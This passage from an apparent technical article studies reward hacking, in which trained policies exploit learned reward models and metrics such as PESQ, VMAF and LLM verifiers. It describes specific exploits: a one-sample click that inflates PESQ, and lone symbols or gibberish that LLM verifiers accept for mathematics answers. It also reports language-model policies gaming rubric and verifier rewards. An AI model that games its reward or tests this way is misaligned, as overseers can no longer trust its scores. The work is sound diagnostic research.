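If the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance, each extra point of predicted score corresponds to 0.8 points of true score. The true score rises more slowly than the prediction but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that the declines they observed came mainly from outputs outside the reward model's training distribution.

Optimisation also searches for the network's mistakes. An adversarial input is one that an attacker or a training process has adjusted, sometimes only slightly, until a network misjudges it. In speech and image work, training uses the learned model's derivatives to move the output in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. The learned model was fitted to the metric's scores but not to its slopes, so the two can slope in different directions even where their scores agree. While an output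 is poor, a real improvement is often the quickest way to raise the prediction. Once most of the real improvements have been made, the steepest direction is more likely to exploit an error in the learned model.

PPO and GRPO don't use those slopes, but they can find the same mistakes by sampling. A fixed reward model rewards a mistake every time it appears, so even a very rare mistake can come to dominate the policy, as in the earlier calculation of a rare exploit.

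### Quality-Net

In an early demonstration, Fu and colleagues made 15,000 noisy recordings by mixing each of 300 clean recordings from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English sentences, with ten kinds of noise at five volumes. They calculated PESQ scores for these and for recordings that an existing enhancement model had cleaned up. They then trained a network, Quality-Net, to predict the score from the clean and degraded versions of a recording.

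As a precaution, they limited how much a tiny change in the sound could change Quality-Net's predicted score. They also restricted the enhancement model to turning down parts of the noisy sound, so it could not add new sounds.

Fu and colleagues first trained the enhancement model on mean squared error until its PESQ score stopped rising. They then froze Quality-Net and trained the enhancement model to minimise (1 − Q)², where Q is the predicted PESQ score, scaled to a maximum of 1. True PESQ on validation recordings rose within a few updates.

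| Test recordings | True PESQ before | True PESQ after | Intelligibility before | Intelligibility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, with unfamiliar noises | 2.467 | 2.569 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Voice Bank | 2.529 | 2.713 | 0.935 | 0.932 |

Intelligibility, scored from 0 to 1 by another standard formula, hardly changed. Fifteen listeners compared pairs of TIMIT recordings and preferred the Quality-Net version to the one from the model trained only on mean squared error (p = 0.00027). At this stage the learned reward had improved both the metric and the speech.

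With many more updates, true PESQ started to fall while predicted PESQ continued to rise. Fu and colleagues report that Quality-Net's gradients pointed the right way only for the first few iterations. They explain that Quality-Net was never trained on speech from the updated enhancement model, and they compare the result to adversarial examples. The paper doesn't give the size of the fall, but any fall is notable given the two precautions. The published gains depended on stopping in time, and a developer can tell when to stop by measuring true PESQ on validation recordings.

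### ProxIQA

Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019) tried the same approach with VMAF in *ProxIQA*. They worked with a neural image compressor, which turns an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Training balances the length of the code against the quality of the rebuilt image, which developers usually measure by mean squared error between pixels. To use VMAF instead, Chen and colleagues trained a small network, ProxIQA, to predict it.

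In their first attempt, they trained the network on existing collections of original and distorted images, froze it, and then trained the compressor to raise the network's prediction. The network scored one rebuilt image 97.74 out of 100, although the image's true VMAF score was 5.35. The average prediction for the compressor's images also quickly approached 100, while their true scores stayed far lower.

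The distortions in public image collections are mostly artificial, such as JPEG compression, blur and added noise. A neural compressor distorts images differently, and its distortions can change as it trains. *Perceptually Optimizing Deep Image Compression* (Chen, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes the proxy network's prediction as an interpolation between its training examples, which can fail badly on an image unlike any of them. Quality-Net had at least trained on some enhanced speech, which may be why it gave useful guidance for a while.

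In the second attempt, the researchers kept scoring the compressor's latest images with VMAF and retraining the network on the results. The predicted and true scores converged early in training. The network was therefore large enough to imitate VMAF closely on these images, and the first attempt had failed because it lacked suitable training data.

Chen and colleagues then asked 41 volunteers, most of whom knew something about image processing, to compare images from the retrained compressor with images from one trained on pixel error. The study used ten photographs at four levels of compression, and each person judged 280 pairs. For the same rated quality, the VMAF-trained compressor needed between 9% and 32.3% less data, averaging 17.7% less. Measured by VMAF, the average saving was 23.4% on the full set of 24 photographs from which the ten came. The human ratings therefore supported much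 of the improvement measured by VMAF, at least for a system whose learned model was kept up to date.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall mathematically. Their "gold" reward model, the stand-in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training of the policy.

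They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the results fitted

- best-of-n: gold score = d(A − B·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B·ln d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger A means faster improvement at first, and a larger B means an earlier and lower peak. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = A/(2B) for best-of-n and d = e^(A/B − 1) for reinforcement learning. In these formulas, the improvement falls back to zero at twice the peak's distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak's distance for reinforcement learning.

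Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

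These results are from 2022 and used the GPT-3 family of models, and the constants must be refitted for each new reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must also depend on how much comparison data the reward model was trained on, so a developer should consider the amount of data when deciding how far to let a policy move.

The "gold" scorer was a neural network with the same architecture as the reward models trained to imitate it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to human judges. With a programmatic metric, a developer can plot the real curve, including its peak, by scoring a sample of outputs from each saved version of the policy.

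### Search without training

The true score can also fall when the policy never changes. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the first model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one.

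With 6-billion-parameter models, the share of problems solved rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the search had begun to find solutions that fooled the verifier. A longer search gives the verifier more correct solutions to choose from, but it also finds more of the rare wrong solutions that the verifier badly overrates, and one of these is chosen if it scores higher than every correct solution.

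Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on a rule's labels. They note that some solutions reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and the rule labels these as correct. But faulty reasoning behind correct answers can't explain the fall beyond 400 candidates, because the number of correct answers itself fell.

### VerifyRM

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) report a more drastic failure in reinforcement learning. They collected 65,000 solutions to mathematics problems from 11 language models. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, and a language model, Qwen3-4B, each judged whether the solutions were correct. The researchers kept the 58,700 solutions on which the two agreed, so the labels came partly from rules. They used this data to train VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that scores a solution given the problem and its reference answer.

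On a standard test of verifiers, VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the rule-based Math-Verify. Hong and colleagues then trained two small policies with GRPO, using different rewards, and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
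| VerifyRM, fixed | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

When VerifyRM stayed fixed, both policies ended up far worse than before training. The paper describes the first policy's loss of accuracy as a 16% relative decrease, but it is 16 percentage points, or 29% of the starting accuracy. That policy improved normally until about step 120. Its accuracy on one benchmark then dropped from 58% to below 52%, and its average reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated VerifyRM, the average reward stayed around 0.5.

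Math-Verify itself makes many mistakes. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Both policies improved when Math-Verify supplied the reward directly, so these errors did not cause the collapse. Filtering the labels may have contributed. It removed about a tenth of the solutions, including the hardest to judge, so VerifyRM was trained on fewer unusual answers of the kind a policy might later produce.

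### Rules and trained verifiers compared

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined the trade-off in more detail in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They tested rule-based verifiers on mathematics answers that GPT-4o had labelled, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human ones. Almost every answer that the rules accepted was correct. But the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because an answer was in a different form from the reference, such as 45° instead of π/4. The rules rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models.

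To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues sent whatever the rule rejected to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to check again. They also fine-tuned this model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. Among the answers the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

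They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three datasets and used GPT-4o to check the rewards during training. Recall in the table is the share of correct answers that the rule accepts. The first two rows show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows results on a science benchmark.

| Training data | Rule's recall | Reward diverges from GPT-4o's | Accuracy with the rule alone | Accuracy with the fine-tuned verifier added |
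|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 94% | after about 450 steps | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 88% | at about 400 steps | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 47% | after about 200 steps | 41.4% | 35.9% |

These accuracies come from the best saved version of each policy, so they understate the damage by the end of training. On DeepscaleR, for instance, the policy eventually collapsed.

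In most of the exploits, the policy answered with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long stretch of gibberish. Any rule that compares answers would reject both, but this system sent rejected answers to the language model, which could still accept them.

The fine-tuned verifier learned from GPT-4o's labels rather than a rule's, so it did not imitate the metric. Its failure is evidence about fixed learned verifiers in general. VerifyRM and the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained are closer to a network that imitates a program.

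### Fixed models that held up

Exploitation does not always appear within a run of ordinary length. For 650 steps, CodeScaler's score rose together with the share of programs that passed their tests. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the language model worked better as a second verifier before fine-tuning than after it. The policy trained with the original model reached 57.3% on DeepscaleR, with no sign of exploitation. But that model was easy to fool, accepting 23.6% of the meaningless symbols that the researchers gave it as answers. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this, in which case a stronger policy might exploit the same verifier.

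Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. The main kinds of attack fooled it at most 1.1% of the time, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They recommend verifiers of this type, partly because a misleading answer has no written reasoning to influence.

VerifyRM is a reason to be cautious about that advice. It also outputs a score directly, and it scored 89.4% on Hong and colleagues' accuracy test, compared with 82.2% for the same version of xVerify. Yet both policies trained against it collapsed. The two verifiers differ in size and training data, and they were used with different policies, so it isn't clear why training collapsed with one and not the other.

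Accuracy was a better guide to reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where language models checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the judge's and panel's scores stayed close. Neither judge had been fine-tuned on a metric's labels.

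These results are compatible if fine-tuning mainly improves accuracy on ordinary answers, while a much larger general model also handles strange ones better. Huang and colleagues' tests partly support this explanation. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics still accepted 12% of the attacks on average.

### The falling score and the metric gap

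Whether a falling "true" score says anything about intended behaviour depends on who or what calculated it.

| Learned scorer | Source of its labels | Source of the "true" score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-Net | PESQ | PESQ |
| ProxIQA, fixed | VMAF | VMAF |
| Cobbe and colleagues' verifier | Match with the correct final answer | Match with the correct final answer |
| VerifyRM | Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, where they agreed | Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks |
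| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

In each of the first three rows, the same metric supplied the labels and the true score, so the growing difference between the two curves is the imitation gap. It doesn't measure the metric gap, because a flaw in PESQ or VMAF would affect the labels and the true score alike. People judged outputs only in the Quality-Net and ProxIQA studies, and only from the successful versions. They did not rate the speech produced after PESQ began to fall or the images from the frozen ProxIQA system.

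A similar divergence can occur without a learned model. In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, it occurred with the program that ignored irrelevant reasons. A policy trained with a language-model judge in the same study did about as well as one trained on the exact score.

Stopping when the metric peaks therefore limits the damage from the imitation gap, but de Oliveira and colleagues' listening test suggests that the quality people care about may have peaked earlier.

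## Finding out which gap a policy exploits

When the learned score and the metric both rise, the policy may have improved at its task or may be exploiting the metric. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a third score that training did not optimise.

### Scoring the same outputs three ways

The developer saves a copy of the policy before training and at intervals during it, then runs each copy on the same held-out inputs with the same settings. The developer scores every output with R and M, and collects independent evidence of U. Ideally that evidence is a blind comparison, in which people choose between two outputs without knowing which copy produced each. A metric that works differently from M costs less than human comparison but provides weaker evidence.

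Between any two copies, the average scores change by

ΔR = ΔU + Δ(metric gap) + Δ(imitation gap)

The imitation gap grows by ΔR − ΔM, which the developer can calculate exactly for these outputs. The metric gap grows by ΔM − ΔU, but human comparisons usually show only whether it has grown.

| R | M | Evidence of U | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | The policy has improved |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | The policy exploits the imitation gap |
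| Up | Up | Down | The policy exploits the metric gap |
| Up or down | Down | Up | The metric has false negatives |
| Down | Down | Down | Training failed, or its benefits don't carry over to these inputs |

A policy can exploit both gaps at once, in which case M rises, R rises further, and U falls.

When R rises and M stays flat, the imitation gap is the first explanation to consider, but the learned model isn't always wrong. In the SeekJudge study, for example, the rules sometimes missed real successes, so people would have to review the disputed attempts to determine which was right.

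A developer who retrains R during the run should score all the copies with the same version of R. Otherwise, a change in score could come from the retraining and not the policy.

Outputs from before and after training should also go through identical processing, because processing alone can change a score. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, measured how easily small changes to a recording fool predictors of speech quality. Their attack used a neural codec to compress each recording into a code, altered the code slightly, and rebuilt the audio from it. The codec changes a predictor's score even when the code isn't altered. The attack seemed to fool one specially hardened predictor 31% of the time when the baseline was the original recordings, but only 8% when the baseline was recordings that had been through the codec unaltered.

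### Choosing independent evidence

A second metric adds little if it shares the first one's flaws. Speech researchers often report PESQ alongside three composite scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, each a weighted sum that includes PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounted for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL on their data. A developer who sees both PESQ and COVL rise therefore learns little more than from PESQ alone.

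A network that predicts listeners' ratings may not detect that a policy is exploiting another such network, though these networks look more independent. Alavi and Williamson used one as the reward to train a small speech-enhancement model with GRPO and no KL penalty, then compared the trained model with its starting version on 824 recordings. NISQA, UTMOS and DNSMOS in the table are other networks of this kind.

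| Score | Average change over three training runs |
|---|---|
| Reward | +0.263 |
| NISQA | +0.335 |
| UTMOS | +0.018 |
| DNSMOS | −0.075 |
| PESQ | −0.226 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio | −6.1 dB |

A developer who used NISQA as independent evidence would have concluded that the speech had improved. NISQA was also the easiest of four common predictors to fool in the researchers' attack tests, which succeeded on 90% of recordings for NISQA and 6% for UTMOS. DNSMOS fell, but it fell just as much with two other rewards that left PESQ almost unchanged, so it didn't help identify the problem. The fall in PESQ varied considerably between runs. There was no listening test, so it isn't known how much worse the speech sounded.

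Whether a metric is independent depends on what the policy was trained to maximise. *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2024) describes a 2023 speech-enhancement competition in which the system with the best DNSMOS score had been trained to raise DNSMOS. Listeners rated it lowest of the systems that reached the listening test. Across the entries, PESQ matched the listeners' ratings better than DNSMOS did. PESQ could serve as outside evidence because DNSMOS, the reward, had been trained on people's ratings, not on PESQ.

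Close and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no listeners. They trained an enhancement model solely to raise its score from a network that predicts human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's output scored 0.88, while the clean original recordings scored only 0.67. An enhancement model can hardly improve that much on the clean speech it is supposed to recover, so these two scores were enough to make the result suspect. The output's PESQ was 1.43, below the 1.97 of the unprocessed noisy recordings, and the output was meaningless sound with a recurring speech-like noise near the start.

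### The PESQetarian

In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) optimised speech for PESQ to see what would happen. In one experiment, they took six noisy recordings and adjusted every sample, the numbers that make up a digital recording, over 25,000 steps to raise an approximate PESQ score.

The approximation, the software package torch-pesq, is a hand-written version of PESQ with usable derivatives. The procedure maximises this score, so it takes R's place in the diagnosis even though it is not a learned model. The researchers used POLQA, the standard that replaced PESQ in 2011, as evidence of U.

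| Score | Role | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | In place of R | 1.89 | 4.40 | +2.51 |
| PESQ | M | 1.91 | 3.76 | +1.85 |
| POLQA | Evidence of U | 3.46 | 2.73 | −0.73 |

The imitation gap grew by 0.66, the amount by which the approximation rose more than real PESQ. If POLQA stands in for U, the metric gap grew by 1.85 + 0.73 = 2.58, about four fifths of the total error. This is a rough estimate, since POLQA and PESQ scores for the same noisy recordings already differed considerably at the start. But it suggests that most of the error would have remained even with a perfect imitation of PESQ.

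POLQA works similarly to PESQ, so the two are not fully independent. But any flaw they share would tend to make them rise together, which makes the fall in POLQA more convincing. On some recordings, real PESQ eventually started to fall while the approximation kept improving. A hand-written substitute can therefore have an imitation gap large enough to exploit.

The researchers also trained a neural network to enhance speech using only torch-pesq. On a standard test set, this network, the PESQetarian of the title, scored 3.82 on real PESQ, compared with 2.78 for the same network trained to minimise squared error. Its POLQA score was 1.46, below the 3.11 of the unprocessed recordings, although POLQA could score only a little over half of the files. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had produced each version. They rated the PESQetarian's speech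 lowest, below the noisy originals, probably because of its high-pitched artefacts.

Some other measures would not have revealed this. ESTOI, a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is, rose from 0.79 for the noisy recordings to 0.84 for the PESQetarian's output. Speech can be easy to understand and still unpleasant to hear, so independent evidence has to come from a measure of the part of U that might have suffered.

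In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a network for raising PESQ while distorting the signal as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then tested the click alone by replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666. Although all the noise was still there, average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

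The click works because PESQ first adjusts the two recordings to the same level, using the sum of their squared samples. One enormous sample dominates that sum, so PESQ gets the level of the degraded recording wrong and badly underestimates its differences from the clean one. The click itself barely affects PESQ's later steps, because they multiply the first sample by zero. De Oliveira and colleagues made torch-pesq essentially immune to the click by estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples. The corrected version's scores still had a correlation of 0.973 with real PESQ scores. The PESQetarian's high-pitched artefacts exploit other weaknesses, which this correction doesn't address.

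### Training with a learned PESQ predictor

The PESQetarian is an extreme case, since most developers combine PESQ with other training objectives. In September 2026, de Oliveira and colleagues studied this combined use in two systems. One was SEMamba, which is normally trained with a discriminator, a network that learns to predict PESQ. The discriminator keeps learning from the enhancement model's latest output, so it is a refreshed reward model. The researchers trained SEMamba with and without the discriminator, keeping the other training objectives the same.

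| Recordings | Training | Discriminator's prediction | True PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dataset | Without discriminator | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| Familiar dataset | With discriminator | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | Without discriminator | 1.78 | 2.21 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | With discriminator | 1.75 | 2.16 |

For the listening test, the researchers chose thirty recordings from each dataset and set them to the same loudness. Twelve experts heard two versions at a time and chose the one that sounded better overall, with three experts judging each recording. Eight of each expert's 56 pairs were for practice or attention checks. The experts preferred the SEMamba trained without the discriminator (p = .030), meaning that a preference at least this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The two models did about equally well on the familiar recordings, and the difference was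 clearer on the unfamiliar ones.

On the unfamiliar recordings, the discriminator also gave the version trained with it a slightly lower score, so R, M and the listeners all agreed. That doesn't fit the explanation that a learned model misled a policy about PESQ. More likely, the discriminator's guidance was useful for recordings like those in training and slightly harmful elsewhere. On the familiar recordings, R and M both rose by less than 0.1 and listeners had no clear preference, which is too little evidence to diagnose anything.

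The evidence is also limited because the panel had only twelve experts and the significance test treats repeated answers from one listener as if they came from different people. The researchers also trained each version only once, so part of the small difference in PESQ could be due to chance. POLQA and the signal-to-distortion ratio did agree with the listeners' judgments on the unfamiliar recordings. DistillMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings, scored the version trained with the discriminator slightly higher.

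### Good speech with a low score

A metric can also fall while quality improves. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a competition in which teams restored speech damaged by noise, echo, compression and other faults. The table compares the overall winner with a purely generative system, which creates new speech based on the damaged recording.

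| Score | Overall winner | Generative system | Damaged recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 2.64 (1st) | 1.34 (21st) | 1.31 (22nd) |
| Listeners' rating, out of 5 | 3.24 (5th) | 3.69 (1st) | 2.13 (22nd) |
| Characters a speech recogniser got right | 79.8% (1st) | 67.9% (21st) | 73.4% (12th) |

These systems are not successive copies of one policy, but they show the pattern that suggests false negatives. PESQ compares a recording with the clean original moment by moment, so it penalises natural-sounding speech that differs in detail. Training on PESQ would steer a policy away from the system that listeners liked best.

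However, the last row of the table shows that a speech recogniser transcribed the generative system's output less accurately than the damaged recordings, which suggests that the system had changed some of the words. The system also came last for preserving the speaker's voice. Listeners rated how each recording sounded, and a fluent sentence with the wrong words can sound excellent. PESQ therefore scored the sound too low, but a low score was partly justified. The loss of accuracy may have been smaller in the recordings that people rated, because those were all in English, while the recogniser's figures cover six languages, including Japanese, which the systems had not been trained on.

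Metrics that work without the clean original can have the same weakness as these listeners. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) describes a model that generates speech from lip movements. Its output sounds good enough to earn high DistillMOS scores even where it doesn't preserve what the speaker said. If the words matter, people in a blind comparison should check them against a transcript or the clean recording.

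### Inflating VMAF

Sharpening a video or increasing its contrast is known to inflate its VMAF score. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary image filters to 618 videos and searched for the settings that raised VMAF most. A filter that increases local contrast raised the score by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%.

They then asked 114 people to choose between versions of six videos. The processed versions had VMAF scores 46% higher on average, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. A large rise in M with a slight fall in U points to the metric gap. The experiment used no learned imitation of VMAF, so the imitation gap can't have contributed.

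Netflix released a variant of VMAF, called VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), that gives less credit for sharpening. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* explains that two of VMAF's component measures respond too strongly to enhancement, and NEG turns off the extra credit in both. The latest version, VMAF v1, uses NEG by default.

NEG is harder to inflate, but it can still be inflated. Siniukov and colleagues found that combining sharpening with brightness adjustment raised NEG scores by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%. Viewers had ranked the same combination last when it was tuned for ordinary VMAF.

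Gradient-based training can do much more damage than a search over filter settings. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) retrained only the decoder of neural image compressors, the part that rebuilds the image. They used Aistov and Koroteev's differentiable rewrite of VMAF NEG directly, whereas the ProxIQA experiments had used a learned imitation of VMAF. On one compressor, the NEG score rose from 79.78 to 85.10, while the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, fell from 31.55 to 13.86 decibels, meaning the average squared pixel error grew about 59-fold.

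Pixel accuracy is a poor guide to how an image looks, so its fall doesn't prove that the images got worse. The researchers didn't run a blind comparison, but their examples do show horizontal lines and rippling around edges. When they added two other image measures to the training objective, the severe artefacts disappeared and NEG still rose a little.

The diagnosis also depends on what viewers are asked. Siniukov and colleagues asked which image looked best, and one filter that visibly changed the original ranked highly. A streaming company that wants to preserve a film-maker's colours would count that change as damage. The same rise in VMAF could therefore be an improvement or exploitation, depending on what the developer wants.

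### Rubrics for language models

Language models often write answers that no program can score, such as medical advice. Developers may score these answers with a rubric, a list of written criteria, each with a weight. Another language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

No program can decide whether an answer "explains when to see a doctor", so there is no M to run when checking a rubric verifier. The best substitute is a more reliable reading of the same rubric. The verifier's errors also arise differently from those of a network that imitates a program, because the verifier applies written instructions using its general knowledge of language instead of learning from a program's scores.

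The three-score method still works with some changes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the verifier's score as R and replaces M with the judgements of three stronger language models that read the same rubric. As evidence of U, it uses comparisons of answers that the same three models made without seeing the rubric.

They measured exploitation of the verifier every 25 training steps, as the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. The table also shows how much overall quality had changed by the end of training. Models judged this quality without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

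| Verifier | Subject | New credits rejected by all three models | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The stronger verifier greatly reduced exploitation of the verifier's mistakes, but quality still fell. In the medical run with that verifier, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. This is the pattern expected when a policy exploits a metric gap, with the rubric as the metric.

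The rubrics' weighting may be the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training made the answers longer and more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational. Running the same training with more weight on avoiding errors and padding would test the explanation.

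The evidence about U also has a weakness, because it comes from language models rather than doctors or patients. The models were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. These criteria are reasonable, but they favour the qualities that the rubrics neglected, so the size of the preference for the original policy may depend partly on the instructions.

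The study also shows that a respected benchmark can fail as independent evidence. HealthBench scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, so the benchmark revealed exploitation of the verifier. With the stronger verifier, the score rose and stayed high to the end, even though the models preferred the original policy's answers when they judged without a rubric. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, so it couldn't reveal a problem caused by rubrics that do the same.

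### When exploitation begins

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints of a policy can hide a period of real improvement before exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to find when exploitation starts. They trained a small language model on a verifier's rubric score with a planted flaw, a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a particular feature, such as self-praise. Since they knew the score without the bonus, they could measure the exploitation directly.

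They dated the start of exploitation to the earliest step at which two smoothed measurements had both passed their thresholds: the average difference between the rewarded score and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contained the shortcut. Requiring both prevents a developer from mistaking a harmless rise in the shortcut, or a temporary difference between the scores, for exploitation. They repeated the calculation with twelve pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

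A developer with a programmatic metric can use the average of R − M as the first measurement. The second requires someone to read the outputs that R scores much higher than M does, identify what they have in common, and count how often it appears.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the run, and the policies never exploited two of the eight planted flaws. It tended to start sooner when the shortcut already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training reinforced it along with the good answers. A policy that shows no exploitation after 300 steps may not have found the flaw yet.

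These runs also give a reason for caution about language-model judges. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted flaw. But it scored higher than that policy on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gave higher scores to the same habits that the flawed reward had encouraged.

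The rubric study includes a way to date the change without a judge. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' scores, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs criteria that a language model can read, so it has no direct equivalent for PESQ, and it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

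Once exploitation starts, it can spread quickly. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues found exploitation, the frequency of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. A developer who saves a copy of the policy only every few hundred steps could therefore miss the transition.

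## Keeping the metric in use during training

A developer who finds a policy exploiting the imitation gap can bring the metric that exposed the problem back into training. Methods for doing this differ in how much the reward depends on the learned model. In some, the learned model still supplies the whole reward, and the metric is used only to correct it from time to time. In others, the metric is the reward, and the learned model only reduces the compute or noise involved in using it.

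### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

MetricGAN, the speech-enhancement method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a learned model as its only reward but never leaves that model fixed for long. Write x for a noisy recording, c for the clean original and G(x) for the enhancement model's output. M is PESQ, rescaled so that 1 is the best possible score. Training repeats three steps:

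1. The enhancement model G cleans up a batch of noisy recordings.
2. PESQ scores the results, and the researchers update the reward model R to reduce the average of (R(c, c) − 1)² + (R(G(x), c) − M(G(x), c))².
3. They hold R fixed and update G to reduce the average of (R(G(x), c) − s)², where s is a target score, normally 1.

The loss in step 2 trains R to give clean speech the maximum score and to match PESQ on G's current output. The loss in step 3 doesn't contain PESQ, so gradients can pass through R to G's weights. If G produces a sound that R scores 0.8 and PESQ scores 0.5, a fixed R would keep rewarding that sound, but step 2 pulls R's score towards 0.5.

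R therefore only has to be accurate near the current outputs. But it is always slightly out of date, because step 3 changes those outputs after step 2 fits R to them.

In a listening test, fifteen people compared MetricGAN's speech with that of two models trained on conventional losses, hearing 20 pairs for each comparison, and clearly preferred MetricGAN's. The researchers also trained the model with a low target s, so that it learned to damage speech, to see what each metric penalises. A low PESQ target mostly made recordings noisier, while a low target for STOI, a measure of intelligibility, removed the speech itself.

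A network that trains only on the latest outputs can forget how to score earlier ones. Fu and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with MetricGAN+, which stores past outputs and their PESQ scores in a replay buffer. Each round of training adds 100 new recordings to the buffer and reuses a random 20% of its contents. PESQ was 2.82 without the buffer, 3.02 when training reused 10% of it, and 3.05 at 20%. Reusing 30% brought no further gain.

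Reusing the stored scores requires no new metric calls, but training slows as the buffer grows. After 400 rounds the buffer would hold 40,000 recordings, so R would train on 8,000 old recordings for every 100 new ones. The researchers also added unprocessed noisy speech to R's training data, the kind of recording that SEMamba's PESQ predictor overrated. That raised PESQ from 2.95 to 3.02.

### How often to retrain

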